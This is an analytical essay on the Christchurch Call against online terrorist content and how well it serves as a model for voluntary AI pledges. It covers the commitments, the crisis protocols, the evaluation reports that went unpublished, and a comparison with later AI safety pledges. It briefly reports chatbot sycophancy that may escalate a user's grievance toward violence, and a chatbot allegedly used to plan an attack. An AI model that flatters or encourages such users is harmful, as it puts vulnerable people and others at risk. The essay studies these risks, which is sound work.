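# The Christchurch Call as a precedent for voluntary AI pledges

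## What is the Christchurch Call, and why was it proposed as a model for AI?

The Christchurch Call to Action is a pledge by governments and technology companies to eliminate terrorist and violent extremist content online. New Zealand and France launched it in Paris on 15 May 2019, two months after a gunman livestreamed his attack on two mosques in the New Zealand city of Christchurch. The pledge is voluntary, and no court enforces it. In June 2023 Jacinda Ardern, who was New Zealand's prime minister at the time of the attack, proposed the Call as a model for governing artificial intelligence. Governments and AI companies have since made several voluntary pledges about AI. The Call is older than any of them, so its record helps show how far people can rely on such pledges.

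### From the attack to the Paris summit

On 15 March 2019 an attacker killed 51 members of Christchurch's Muslim community and broadcast 17 minutes of the attack on Facebook. Copies spread to other platforms within hours. Facebook blocked or removed 1.5 million copies in the first day, and YouTube measured one upload per second, as Ardern recalled in *There's a model for governing AI. Here it is* (2023). By her account, existing institutions were not equipped for the problem, so she looked for a coalition. France had already begun work on online extremism and held the G7 presidency that year. She approached President Emmanuel Macron, and he agreed to help draft a call to action.

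Seventeen governments, the European Commission and eight online services adopted the Christchurch Call. According to the New Zealand Law Society's *Christchurch Call adopted by many nations*, Canada, the United Kingdom, Indonesia, Jordan and Senegal were among those present in Paris, while Germany, India, Japan and others signed remotely. The services were Amazon, Facebook, Dailymotion, Google, Microsoft, Qwant, Twitter and YouTube (which Google owns). *The Christchurch Call and the Failure of U.S. Leadership*, from the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab, described the Call as the first major multilateral statement that governments and Silicon Valley giants had signed together.

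### The 25 commitments

The Christchurch Call is three pages long. It contains five commitments by governments, seven by "online service providers" and thirteen by both jointly. It does not define terrorist and violent extremist content, so each signatory decides what the pledge covers.

Governments left themselves the most discretion. They commit to "counter the drivers" of extremism through education, media literacy and "the fight against inequality", to enforce existing laws, to encourage ethical reporting of attacks and to support industry standards for such reporting. On the central matter, the use of online services to spread extremist material, they promise only to "consider appropriate action", such as help for smaller providers, voluntary industry standards, and "regulatory or policy measures" compatible with an open internet. A government could keep this commitment by holding one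 meeting on the subject and then doing nothing. The text mentions new regulation only here, so the founders left it possible without promising any.

The companies' clause on livestreaming is much firmer. They commit to "implement immediate, effective measures to mitigate the specific risk" that such content spreads through live video, including by identifying streams for "real-time review". This specifies an action, a time, a risk and an example of the means. After another livestreamed attack, anyone could ask Facebook what it had changed since Christchurch. But the signatories never defined "effective", for example by setting a maximum number of minutes before a stream is taken down or a share of copies that a platform should catch on upload.

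The companies' other commitments fall somewhere in between:

- They will take "transparent, specific measures seeking to prevent" uploads, and will remove what gets through immediately and permanently. One suggested tool is a shared database of hashes, which are digital fingerprints that let one platform recognise a file another platform has already found.
- They will publish their rules on this content, enforce them, and give users a way to appeal.
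- They will report publicly and regularly on how much they detect and remove, in a way that is "measurable and supported by clear methodology".
- They will review algorithms that may "drive users towards" extremist material and make changes where this happens, though without giving up trade secrets.
- They will work together, for instance by investing in the Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism, a body that the industry itself founded.

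The joint commitment with the most practical weight concerns the hours after an attack. Governments and companies promise processes for responding "rapidly, effectively and in a coordinated manner", which "may require" a shared crisis protocol. This commitment led to the Call's crisis response protocol, a procedure for alerting governments and companies when an attack has an online component. Other joint commitments cover research, technical help for small platforms, cooperation with police and respect for human rights. The final joint commitment is so weak that it is difficult to see how anyone could break it. Signatories only "acknowledge" that they and civil society "may wish to take further cooperative action" on other harmful content.

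None of the 25 commitments has a deadline or a penalty, and the signatories appointed nobody to judge whether they had complied. The Dangerous Speech Project, a research group, found the text "largely vague and symbolic" in its *Response to the Christchurch Call*, though perhaps worthwhile because it pushed companies to collaborate more. The digital rights organisation Access Now preferred the Call to the European Union's proposed regulation on terrorist content and to an Australian law that made social media executives criminally liable, because the Call treats human rights both as a goal and as a limit on government action. The human rights qualifiers that Access Now favoured restrict what signatories may do in the Call's name, which is a real protection because governments can stretch the word "extremist". The charge of vagueness applies to verbs such as "consider" and "encourage", which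 limit how much signatories have to do.

### How multistakeholder was it?

Supporters of the Call describe it as multistakeholder, meaning that governments, companies and civil society (advocacy groups, researchers and the communities that attacks affect) all take part in making or carrying out decisions. The idea comes from the bodies that run the internet's technical infrastructure, such as the Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers (ICANN), the non-profit that coordinates domain names. Badiei (2024) explains in *The Christchurch Call to Action Foundation Should Be Governed* that ICANN's bylaws set out what each group of stakeholders does, and that those groups help choose its board. Civil society can therefore hold ICANN to written rules when others would prefer to ignore civil society.

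The drafting of the Call did not meet that standard. Ardern says that industry, civil society and other governments were all invited "to join us at the table" and agree on a set of actions. According to Badiei, however, the commitments came out of bilateral negotiations between governments and major technology companies. Badiei reports that civil society groups saw the text once it was final and could not change it, so they wrote their own position statement before the Paris meeting. Access Now likewise complained that the process kept civil society apart from governments and companies, even though the document gives it a part in the implementation. The document adopted in Paris is an agreement between governments and large platforms, which fits the critics' version better than Ardern's. Civil society makes none of the 25 commitments, and its role is to give advice, promote transparency and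 help users with appeals.

The label suits the years after 2019 somewhat better. To make up for the missing consultation, New Zealand and France convened the Christchurch Call Advisory Network, whose members include human rights organisations, advocates of an open internet, violence prevention groups and representatives of affected communities. Badiei says the Call has come "a long way". But Dia Kayyali of the human rights organisation Mnemonic told a panel that civil society still had only a consultative role in the Call, and warned that civil society groups can become window dressing in such initiatives, according to Digital Watch's summary, *Multistakeholder initiatives in content governance*.

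### Members and money

Membership grew quickly, then levelled off among governments while companies continued to join. By the time the video service Zoom and the games platform Roblox signed, the Call had over 55 governments and 12 online services, according to *Zoom and Roblox join the Christchurch Call*, a notice from New Zealand's foreign ministry (MFAT). In May 2024 it had 56 governments, 19 online services, 13 partner organisations and more than 50 civil society groups, according to the *Joint Statement Of Christopher Luxon And Emmanuel Macron*.

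The United States, home to most of the large platforms, stayed out at first. In 2019 the Trump administration said it supported the Call's goals but was "not currently in a position to join the endorsement", as quoted in Yeni Şafak's *US declines to join Christchurch Call to Action*. It was worried about the First Amendment, which protects free speech, and argued instead that "the best tool to defeat terrorist speech is productive speech", HSToday reported. The Biden administration joined on 7 May 2021 but said it would take no steps that violated the First Amendment or reasonable expectations of privacy, according to Psaki (2021), *Statement by Press Secretary Jen Psaki*. It accepted the same 25 commitments that the Trump administration had declined, which suggests that they bound a government to rather little.

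The American position in 2026 is less clear, though the 2021 accession appears to stand formally. On 7 January President Trump ordered withdrawal from 66 international bodies. The list in the Federal Register's *Withdrawing the United States From International Organizations, Conventions, and Treaties* (2026) includes two bodies with related aims: the Freedom Online Coalition, a group of governments that promotes internet freedom, and the Global Counterterrorism Forum, which the drafters of the Call had praised by name. The Call is not on the list, but this is weak evidence of continued support, because the review behind the list covered treaties and intergovernmental organisations, and the Call is neither. Trump's memorandum also left the review open, and Just Security's *U.S. Withdrawal from International Cyber Organizations Weakens Global Cooperation Against Cyber Threats* warned that more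 departures could follow.

For its first five years the Call had no organisation of its own. French and New Zealand officials ran the secretariat, working groups met during the year, and leaders met annually to set priorities. On 1 July 2024 the Christchurch Call Foundation, a charity based in Wellington, took over the secretariat, and New Zealand's public funding stopped. Ardern, until then the prime minister's unpaid special envoy for the Call, became the Foundation's patron. The Foundation is small. In the year to March 2025 it took in NZ$3.7 million and spent NZ$2.3 million, according to the Charities Register's *The Christchurch Call Foundation*. One known funder, the American philanthropic foundation Carnegie, made a grant for the launch in December 2024 and a two-year grant in March 2026, according to the Carnegie Corporation of New York's *The Christchurch Call Foundation*.

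Technology companies are also expected to fund the Foundation, which is awkward because part of its purpose is to get those companies to keep their word. Wolbers (2024), in *The Christchurch Call to Action Loses Its Government Funding*, names Meta and Microsoft as examples and defends the arrangement. She argues that companies that pay have a stake in the outcome, and that payment helps to separate serious companies from those seeking good publicity. However, her own comparison with Meta's Oversight Board, where she used to work, is not very encouraging. Meta has given the Board over $280 million and has implemented 71% of its recommendations. As a different safeguard, Badiei wanted civil society to have a written role and the whole community to have a say in choosing the Foundation's board.

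### Ardern's argument

Ardern made her proposal in the Washington Post on 9 June 2023. The month before, the heads of OpenAI and Google and the president of Microsoft had each put forward plans for governing AI. Ardern wrote about "how oversight is developed", on which she claimed "bitter experience", and said she had no expertise in what the rules should contain.

Ardern began by arguing that AI is "evolving too quickly for any single regulatory fix", so solutions have to be "dynamic". The passage appears in NZEDGE's *Jacinda Ardern Says There's a Model to Govern AI*. Under the Call, leaders revisited priorities every year instead of fixing them in a statute. Her argument is a fair objection to a single rigid law but a weaker one to regulation in general, since a legislature can also create a regulator and let it update the rules.

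She also argued that solutions must be "operable across jurisdictions", because the technology, like the Christchurch video, crosses borders. That is hard to dispute, but it supports a treaty as much as it supports a voluntary pledge.

The argument depends mainly on the claim that "government alone can't do the job" and that responsibility extends to those who develop AI. This was true of the video in 2019, because only the platforms could find and delete the copies. AI developers similarly know things about their models that governments do not, so companies must take part. But their part need not be voluntary, because a law can oblige a company to share what it knows.

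Finally, Ardern offered the Call as proof that joint work is possible. She wrote that the most useful thing it could add to the debate was "the model itself", in which companies, officials, academics and civil society had reached agreement and then made progress. Her evidence of progress included the crisis protocols, which she credited with a quick response to the 2022 shooting in Buffalo, and a research partnership on how algorithms steer users, which she thought would also reveal how people and AI interact. She concluded from all this that collaboration was "the only option". Her premises support only the more modest conclusion that no workable scheme can leave the companies out. The Call also shows only that these groups can reach an agreement. The essay gives little evidence that the signatories then did what they had promised, which has to be checked against the record.

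Wolbers (2024) made a fuller academic case a year later in *The Future of the Christchurch Call to Action*, an article in a law journal at Case Western Reserve University. She argues that multistakeholder governance is the best approach to every issue in governing what users post online. In her view, government regulation cannot solve these problems, and companies neither can nor should set the rules alone. Her reasons, given in her piece on the Call's funding, are that democracies cannot easily ban speech that is "lawful but awful" without infringing free expression, and that national officials cannot effectively censor a network designed to cross borders. Wolbers is not a detached observer, since the article grew out of six months' work with the Call's own team, according to her session description in the Internet Governance Forum's *Multistakeholder Model for Terrorist Content* (2023).

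Her reasoning applies only partly to AI. It fits well enough for what a chatbot writes, where free expression is again at stake. It is much less relevant to, for example, whether a developer should test a model for dangerous abilities before release, since a rule requiring the test need not ban anyone's speech. Wolbers also says that solutions should "build in accountability mechanisms for both governments and companies". Ardern's essay omits this condition, and the 2019 text lacks such mechanisms.

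### OpenAI and Anthropic sign

Five months after Ardern's essay, the leading AI developers OpenAI and Anthropic joined the Call at a summit in Paris on 10 November 2023, together with the chat platform Discord and the video site Vimeo, as reported in Axios' *New Zealand's Ardern drafts AI in the fight against extremist content* (2023). Governments had issued the Bletchley Declaration on AI safety little more than a week earlier, but the Paris summit had a more specific concern, AI-generated terrorist content. The organisation Tech Against Terrorism estimated that around 5,000 pieces were being produced each week. Hash databases can miss new or altered images because they recognise only files that someone has already logged. Ardern also saw AI as a useful moderator, faster than people and less easily harmed by the material.

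The two companies took on the seven commitments for online service providers and the thirteen joint ones when they signed. These fit an AI developer badly. The drafters had social media in mind, and their key terms are upload, dissemination, removal and livestreaming. A company whose product writes text for one user at a time has little to take down. The clause on algorithms that may "drive users towards" extremist content fits best, since a chatbot could do that in conversation. But no commitment requires a company to stop its model from producing such content. The word "production" appears once in the 25 commitments, in the governments' promise to enforce existing law. Companies also have no duty to warn the police about a dangerous user, only to provide "appropriate cooperation" in investigating illegal activity connected with content they have detected or removed.

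Both gaps became pressing in February 2026, after a mass shooting at Tumbler Ridge in Canada. *Can AI Chatbots Safely Navigate Conversations Involving Radicalization to Violence?*, by Windeler and Rice, reports that the attacker allegedly planned it with ChatGPT and that OpenAI had not contacted the local police despite recommendations from its safety team. Rice advises the Foundation, which is building a test of chatbots with Digital Public Square. In the test, simulated users who seem vulnerable to radicalisation hold long conversations with a chatbot, and human and AI judges score its replies against a rubric that experts helped to write. The Foundation has also been in talks with ThroughLine, a contractor that directs at-risk users of OpenAI's and Anthropic's products to crisis support and wants to extend the service to violent extremism, according to The Star's *Crisis contractor for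 OpenAI, Anthropic eyes a move to combat extremism* (2026). These projects are useful, but they belong to the Foundation and its partners and add nothing to what the companies promised in 2023.

OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, admitted at the time that the company had "a lot to learn" about suppressing terrorist content, and said its main safety strategy was to release its technology gradually while improving it. The Call would not require OpenAI to report much of what it learned. Its text commits companies to regular public reporting, but Axios found that signatories had "virtually no reporting requirements" in practice, which left them free to cut moderation staff while taking credit for signing. A report on the Call's progress, released around the time of the summit, included only two companies, Google and Microsoft.

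## What has the Call achieved, and has anyone been able to check?

### The crisis response protocol

The Call's most concrete product is its crisis response protocol, which its founders announced at the United Nations in September 2019. Ardern described it as a shared set of expectations about exactly whom to contact after an attack, according to Scoop's *Christchurch Call*. She said New Zealand had been "left scrambling" after the mosque attacks.

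The Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism (GIFCT), the industry's own body, built a second protocol out of the Call's, and the two work together. New Zealand officials compared these and several national protocols in a study published with Saltman (2022), *Introducing 2022 GIFCT Working Group Outputs*. Their study and GIFCT's own notices give roughly these steps:

1. A government or company learns of an attack with an online element and alerts its contacts. For most governments outside the EU, the Call's protocol is the only way to start a collective response.
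2. Officials look at the content. It has to show or call for imminent serious harm to life, and it has to have a link to a suspected terrorist or violent extremist attack.
3. They decide whether this is a crisis. A risk matrix, which the Call took from the EU's protocol, helps them judge how fast the material is spreading and how many countries and services it may reach. What they need to know is whether everyday procedures can cope.
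4. GIFCT applies its own test. The attacker or an accomplice must have produced video of murder or attempted murder, and the video must be on a member's platform or spreading so widely that it will inevitably get there. If so, GIFCT alerts its members and the affected government, and members start sharing hashes of the material.
5. Each company searches its own service for matches and decides under its own rules what to remove.
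6. When attempts to upload new versions die down, GIFCT ends the activation and holds a debrief.

The protocols do not oblige companies to delete anything, and they are rarely activated. By June 2022 GIFCT had contacted its members about more than 270 attacks but had activated its top-level protocol only three times, according to GIFCT's *Incident Response* (2022). The New Zealand officials thought activations should be rare, because people who decide quickly make mistakes that can infringe human rights. They conceded that the protocols had not led to many coordinated takedowns, and saw the main benefits as better contacts and earlier warning.

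### What happened after Buffalo

On 14 May 2022 a gunman killed ten people at a supermarket in a mostly Black neighbourhood of Buffalo, New York, and streamed the attack on Twitch, Amazon's live video service. Twitch cut the stream less than two minutes after the violence began, and at most 28 people saw any of it live, according to *The Buffalo Attack* (2022), a report by the British communications regulator Ofcom. The Christchurch stream had run for 17 minutes. When a gunman attacked a synagogue in Halle, Germany, in October 2019, his broadcast stayed up on Twitch for 35 minutes, according to ADL's *Agnostic About Extremism*. Twitch had become much faster at cutting off livestreamed attacks, and livestreaming is the subject on which the Call's text is firmest.

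Somebody recorded the stream of the Buffalo shooting, and a clip on the video site Streamable drew more than three million views before it was removed, as Deccan Herald's *After Buffalo shooting video spreads, social platforms face questions* reported. Users shared links to it hundreds of times on Facebook and Twitter.

Paul Ash, who headed the Call's work in the New Zealand government, nevertheless said that the video had not gone viral and credited the Call's protocols with the faster response, according to Re: News (2022). He was speaking only about a day after the attack, which may excuse the first claim. The second does not fit the timing. GIFCT (2022) recorded that it activated its protocol at 4:52 pm local time, about two hours after the attack according to Ofcom. Twitch had cut the stream long before then, using its own detection tools, round-the-clock reviewers and user reports.

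The protocol's main contribution came afterwards, when GIFCT's members added about 870 visually distinct items (740 images and 130 videos) to the shared hash database over the next day or so. The count shows how many variants people made, and so how hard some of them were trying to get past the filters. GIFCT itself points out that the count does not show how far the footage reached.

The database had two gaps. Many users posted links to the video rather than the video. GIFCT had announced a year earlier that it would add hashes of links and of PDF manifestos, but neither was ready. The small sites that hosted the footage also tended not to be GIFCT members, so they could not use the database. Tech Against Terrorism, which alerts any platform, GIFCT member or not, had found 105 copies of the video and manifesto on 26 platforms by 19 May.

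Ofcom's own verdict is unclear. In its summary, Ofcom credits the Call, GIFCT and similar schemes with a "notable impact" on the spread of such footage since Christchurch. Further on, it compares Buffalo with a shooting in Memphis four months later, which the gunman also partly streamed. GIFCT activated its protocol both times, yet the Buffalo footage spread much more widely, apparently because a small and committed far-right following promoted it. Ofcom concluded that industry responses seemed to have played "very little role in determining spread". The comparison can't support that conclusion, because the protocol was active in both cases. It can show that ideology matters, but not how far the Buffalo video would have spread without any protocol.

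The protocols also depend on companies choosing to use them properly. After Hamas attacked Israel in October 2023, Ardern told Axios that in many cases the protocols had not been "deployed appropriately". She linked this to job cuts at the big technology firms.

### How much was the Call's doing?

The Call's best claim to credit is the reform of GIFCT, which Facebook, Microsoft, Twitter and YouTube founded in 2017. At the September 2019 meeting in New York, leaders announced that GIFCT would become an independent body with its own staff and drive much of the industry's work on the Call, OpenGov Asia reported. New Zealand and France joined its new advisory committee. GIFCT had 19 members by late 2022, but it was not fully independent because the four founding companies still made up its operating board. The consultancy BSR, which assessed GIFCT's effect on human rights, did not think this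 arrangement could last.

The timing of the protocols is also some evidence that the Call had an effect. Britain has had one since 2017, but all the others in the New Zealand study date from the second half of 2019, just after the Paris summit, and their owners had all backed the Call. But the effect of the Call is hard to separate from the effect of the attack, because governments and companies that had just watched the Christchurch video spread would probably have done something even without the Call.

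*Online violent content after five years of the Christchurch Call*, from the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, attributes most of the real gains to the platforms. For example, the Call promoted a tool that Google developed for smaller platforms. The article considers it "highly likely" that such tools would have appeared anyway. That may be true of the tools, which suited their makers, but the argument is less convincing for a contact system between dozens of governments and rival companies, because no single company had much reason to build one.

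British law may also have made Twitch faster. Since November 2020 it has required video platforms established in the UK, including Twitch, to protect users from terrorist material. After Buffalo, Ofcom called urgent meetings with Twitch, TikTok and the video site BitChute, and considered whether they had broken the rules before deciding against formal investigations. The Call's officials held a debrief. Amazon, which owns Twitch, had signed the Call in May 2019, but that was clearly not enough, because five months later the Halle stream stayed up for 35 minutes. The British rules came into force between Halle and Buffalo. This timing doesn't prove that the law made Twitch faster, since the company must also have learned something from Halle.

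New Zealand's officials came to think that regulation might help the Call. *Update on the Christchurch Call to Eliminate Terrorist and Violent Extremist Content* (2023), a paper for the cabinet from the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet (DPMC), discusses the EU's Digital Services Act, which makes large platforms assess their risks and submit to outside audits. DPMC officials hoped that regulators would accept the Call's protocols and tools as a way for platforms to reduce those risks. They also complained that new laws were taking up a lot of their partners' time.

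### Opening up the algorithms

According to DPMC, the companies had put substantial effort into improving their recommendation algorithms by 2023, but it was difficult to know what the changes had achieved without independent study. Researchers needed sensitive user data, and privacy law and ethical concerns made it hard to obtain.

The Christchurch Call Initiative on Algorithmic Outcomes was meant to get round this problem. New Zealand, the United States, Twitter and Microsoft launched it in September 2022 with OpenMined, a non-profit that makes privacy software, according to AmCham's copy of the announcement. Microsoft pledged $500,000. Researchers at the Global Partnership on AI (GPAI), an intergovernmental body, had spent the previous year asking companies to host a study of this kind, often through governments, according to GPAI's *Transparency Mechanisms for Social Media Recommender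 Algorithms*. RNZ (2022), New Zealand's public broadcaster, asked whether the project could work without the biggest platforms.

Researchers use OpenMined's software, PySyft, to send a query to the platform, which runs it on its own data and returns only the result. A second tool, OpenDP, applies differential privacy, which adds a small, calculated amount of random noise to results so that nobody can tell from them whether a particular person is in the data. Researchers get usable statistics about what an algorithm recommends without handling anyone's records.

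OpenMined's *New Research Shows Promise for Safe, Secure & Private Auditing of Social Media Algorithms* describes how outside researchers used these tools to audit the recommendation systems of LinkedIn and Dailymotion. Microsoft's LinkedIn opened about 70 million rows of data on what its algorithm had shown users, according to OpenDP. Twitter had helped launch the project, but these audits did not cover it.

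The Initiative then published a technical report on this first phase. It shows that outsiders can audit a working recommendation system without seeing private data, which removes one of the platforms' stronger arguments for refusing. It does much less to answer the original question of how algorithms contribute to radicalisation, because LinkedIn is a professional networking site where few people are likely to have been radicalised. Access also still depended on a company's consent. The EU's new law gives researchers a legal route to platform data, though in 2023 the authorities had not yet worked out how to reconcile it with privacy rules.

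### Testing chatbots: Elevate

A chatbot is easier to study from outside, because a tester can talk to it. The Foundation's chatbot test, now called Elevate, has covered 11 chatbots. Mackenzie Rice of the Foundation explained its design in an interview with the writer Nina Jankowicz, *Can AI Chatbots Push Someone Toward Violence?* (2026). Most previous safety work on AI and terrorism had looked at practical help with attacks, weapons or propaganda, but Rice's team wanted to study an earlier stage, when a person's motivation to cause harm is still forming. They suspected that sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to tell users what they want to hear, might make a grievance worse.

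The team based its scenarios on open-source research into real extremist behaviour. According to Windeler and Rice, a panel that included people who work with those leaving extremist movements then checked the scenarios for realism. Some simulated users are looking for information, and the chatbot has to detect the risk and refuse, or at least withhold part of the answer. Others have a grievance, which the chatbot has to avoid escalating.

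To decide what counts as safe, the Foundation held workshops, online and in person, with governments, civil society, researchers and platforms from the Call's community. Participants agreed most on three criteria. The baseline is "avoiding ideological escalation", which means a chatbot must not endorse extremist ideas or raise them unprompted. OpenAI and Anthropic both belong to this community, so chatbot makers may have had some say in the standard for judging chatbots. This is common in multistakeholder processes, and it matters less if the Foundation publishes the criteria and conversations so that others can challenge them.

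A chatbot fails a conversation when most of the judges fail it. Rice's team did not require unanimity, because people disagree about where venting ends and danger begins. Under a unanimity rule, one lenient judge could have kept any chatbot from failing. But under the majority rule, a conversation can pass even if a sizeable minority of experts found it dangerous. For a risk like this one, it is useful to know how the judges split as well as the verdict. Rice presents the benchmark as a first attempt that the community will refine.

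Elevate brings some outside scrutiny to AI products, but it measures how chatbots behave, not whether OpenAI, Anthropic or anyone else has kept the Call's 25 commitments. The one serious attempt to check this for any group of signatories ended badly.

### The unpublished evaluations

Signatories had almost no reporting requirements, so anyone who wanted to know what they had done had to ask. The founders, the New Zealand and French governments, asked first. About eighteen months after the Paris summit, they asked the Call's community how signatories had carried out the commitments, and they summarised the responses in *Christchurch Call community consultation*. The consultation is useful for finding out what signatories think they have done, but someone else has to check whether they did it.

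In May 2022 the Advisory Network decided to try to assess whether signatories were complying with the Call. It chose ten for a pilot: the governments of Australia, Canada, France, India, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, and the companies Google (with YouTube), Meta, Microsoft and Twitter. The Network designed the project itself and used its own limited resources. Its members were volunteers in different time zones, and New Zealand and France supported a part-time administrator. The members surveyed the signatories, did desk research on what each had done, and drafted reports on their compliance.

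Internet Governance Project, a research group at Georgia Tech in the United States that belonged to the Network, said in its resignation statement that governments and companies objected after the signatories saw the drafts. The objections included some from more senior people than those who had dealt with the evaluators. According to the statement, the Network was "strongly discouraged" from publishing and heard that some countries would refuse to deal with it in future, while relations with others would become "more senior, more formal and more strained". A majority of the members then voted not to release the reports.

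The Project left on 9 November 2023, the day before the Paris summit at which OpenAI and Anthropic joined the Call. It said it could not justify more work on processes that offered "only the appearance of accountability and input, not the reality". It praised the good faith of France and New Zealand and was harshest about other civil society groups, which it believed withheld criticism to protect their access to governments. Its founder, Milton Mueller, later said on the radio that the Project had decided the Network was a waste of time.

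This is one side's account, but New Zealand's government has confirmed much of it. In reply to an official information request, the prime minister's department acknowledged that there had been objections and that the secretariat had warned that publication could undermine trust within the Call's community (Crump, 2024, *Christchurch Call pressured its advisory network not to release critical reports of member countries*). It described the vote more favourably, as a majority decision to publish "a fuller summary of key findings and recommendations". It would not release the objections, saying that they were confidential and that releasing them could harm New Zealand's international relations, so it is impossible to judge whether they were fair. The drafts were a first attempt by volunteers and may have contained real errors, but the usual remedy is to correct the errors or print the signatory's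 reply beside the finding.

The Christchurch Call Advisory Network did publish a 20-page *Christchurch Call evaluation report* (2023). Its executive summary is diplomatic, describing the pilot as an opportunity to engage with signatories and the Call as "an influential global convening body". The key findings, as Crump quotes them, are blunter. The evaluators had much more trouble finding evidence that signatories had implemented their commitments "beyond declarations of intent to do so". When signatories had acted in response to the Call, they rarely said so, which made its effect difficult to measure.

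The Network made public its main conclusion, that the evidence is thin, but kept its reports on individual signatories private. Voluntary pledges rely mainly on embarrassment for enforcement, and a general finding doesn't embarrass any particular signatory.

The officials who ran the secretariat were also in an awkward position, because they worked for France and New Zealand, two of the ten governments that the reports assessed. Nobody has shown that they advised against publication to protect their own governments, and the Project's praise for both suggests that they didn't.

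### Replies and proposals for reform

Ash defends the Call by arguing that its members have stayed engaged and that no attack video since 2019 has spread as the Christchurch one did. Continued engagement is weak evidence, because staying in the Call requires so little of a signatory. The second point is stronger, but a video can spread less than the Christchurch one and still be widely seen, as a single Buffalo clip was, with three million views.

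A spokesperson for the Call said in April 2024 that the leaders' summit of November 2023 had endorsed work on a new process for evaluating the community against its commitments. All the groups would take part, and the process would draw on the pilot. It would be broader than the Network's attempt, but it would also give a role in the evaluation to the signatories, whose objections had stopped the last one from being published in full.

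Wolbers thinks the Foundation's independence from government funding helps. It deals with part of the problem, since the secretariat no longer sits inside two of the signatory governments. But four of the ten signatories in the pilot were companies, and a Foundation that takes money from Meta or Microsoft might find a critical report on either company as uncomfortable as the old secretariat found one on a friendly government.

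Badiei would change who holds power. In Tech Policy Press, she asked for a written role for civil society, an elected board and, in the meantime, clear lines of communication with the present board. Under the spelling Badii, she was one of the Network's co-chairs in 2022, while the evaluation was under way. She and two colleagues also wrote a warm account of that year's summit, *The Christchurch Call Leaders Summit 20 September 2022* (Badii, Rahman and Vaughan).

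Elected board members would be harder to ignore than volunteer advisers. But they might not have gotten the reports published, because the votes that kept the reports private came from civil society groups. Those groups feared losing their access to governments, which gave them nearly all their influence. The defined powers that Badiei asks for would help most if they included a right to publish evaluations over a signatory's objection and a guarantee that the Network keeps its place in meetings afterwards.

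## How do the later AI pledges differ from the Call?

Since Ardern published her essay, companies and governments have made four prominent pledges about frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. AI companies made the first at the White House in July 2023. Governments agreed the Bletchley Declaration at a British summit that November, and companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. The newest is the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, which came out of a meeting Macron hosted on 9 November 2026. All four are voluntary, like the Christchurch Call.

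| | Christchurch Call (2019) | White House commitments (2023) | Bletchley Declaration (2023) | Frontier AI Safety Commitments (2024) | Paris Call (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who promised | 17 governments, the European Commission and 8 online services at launch | 7 companies in July, 8 more in September | 28 countries and the EU; New Zealand joined in 2024 | 16 companies, later 20 | 6 governments, 10 companies and 4 civil society groups on Canada's first list |
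| Who drafted | New Zealand and France, in talks with large platforms | Not stated; the White House "secured" the promises | Not stated; the UK hosted | Companies, with the UK and South Korea | Not stated; France hosted |
| Main promise | Keep terrorist content offline and respond jointly to attacks | Test and secure new models, and report on them | Study shared risks and develop national policies | Publish a safety framework and act on its risk thresholds | Build a common evaluation framework, be able to shut models down, share alerts |
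| Deadline | None | None, but a report with each significant new model | None | February 2025 for the framework | None |
| Who reports | Companies, "regularly" | Companies | Nobody | Companies | All signatories, on non-sensitive test results |
| Who checks compliance | Nobody | Nobody | Nobody | Nobody; companies explain any outside role | National authorities, for standards they set or recognise |
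| Civil society | Advises | Companies engage with it "as appropriate" | A partner in general terms | Whatever role each company gives it | Signs, but has no monitoring role |
| Permanent body | Secretariat, then the Foundation | None; companies to set up or join a forum | None for the declaration; the UK launched an AI Safety Institute | None for the companies; governments agreed to link safety institutes | None; signatories may explore a "cooperation mechanism" |

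### Who made the promises

Only companies made commitments in the White House pledges, though the administration said it would pursue an executive order and legislation. *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), a fact sheet in AGORA, a database of AI policy documents, lists the first seven companies as Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) announced eight more in September 2023, including Nvidia, IBM, Cohere and Palantir.

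Only governments, including those of the United States and China, signed the UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023). The declaration says that developers of frontier AI have "a particularly strong responsibility" for safety and encourages them to be open about their plans. Several developers attended the summit, and in a separate chair's statement, the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), ten countries, the EU and companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta "recognised the importance" of collaborating on tests of the next generation of models. That wording is more an opinion than a promise, and China was not part of the statement.

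In Seoul, companies and governments made separate pledges on thresholds for severe AI risks. Sixteen companies, including China's Zhipu.ai and two from the United Arab Emirates, promised to set thresholds. According to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, 27 nations agreed to develop their own shared thresholds. The companies' thresholds "should align with relevant international agreements", so a government agreement could have shaped them. But the companies had a deadline that applied whether or not governments reached an agreement.

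The 2026 Paris Call is again a joint pledge by governments and companies. Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway signed it with ten companies, among them OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral, according to the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026). Its layout is much like the Christchurch Call's, with some promises for policy makers, some for developers and some for everyone. The governments' firmest promise is to offer whistleblowers confidential channels and protection from retaliation. They only "recognize the need" for clear laws on who should pay for large-scale damage. Developers commit to mechanisms that can shut down models within their control, including during training and internal use.

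Governments have published slightly different versions of the declaration. The Dutch government's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), dated a day later, adds Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom to the signatories and leaves out the company Sakana AI. Canada described the declaration as open to new endorsements, which would explain the additions but not the omission. The Dutch version and the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) include "verification" among the areas that urgently need results, while the Canadian version does not.

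Google and Meta, two of the most important developers, did not sign the Paris Call, and neither did the United States or China, although the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the meeting, as Stanciuc reported in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (2026). The Christchurch Call also began without the United States, but Google and Facebook joined it on the first day. Google and Meta had also signed the Seoul pledge, so on this point the Paris Call covers less of the industry than its predecessor.

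A joint pledge by governments and companies helps most when one side can keep its promise only if the other acts. A company's warning about a dangerous incident, for example, is of little use unless someone in government is ready to receive it. In Seoul, companies promised to share sensitive details with "trusted actors" such as their home governments, but no government promised in the same text to do anything with them. Joint pledges also have a drawback, as the Call's unpublished evaluations showed, because governments that might have pressed companies for answers had their own records to defend. The Biden administration made no promises at the White House, so it had no such conflict, though it did have an interest in calling its own initiative a success.

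### What could an outsider check?

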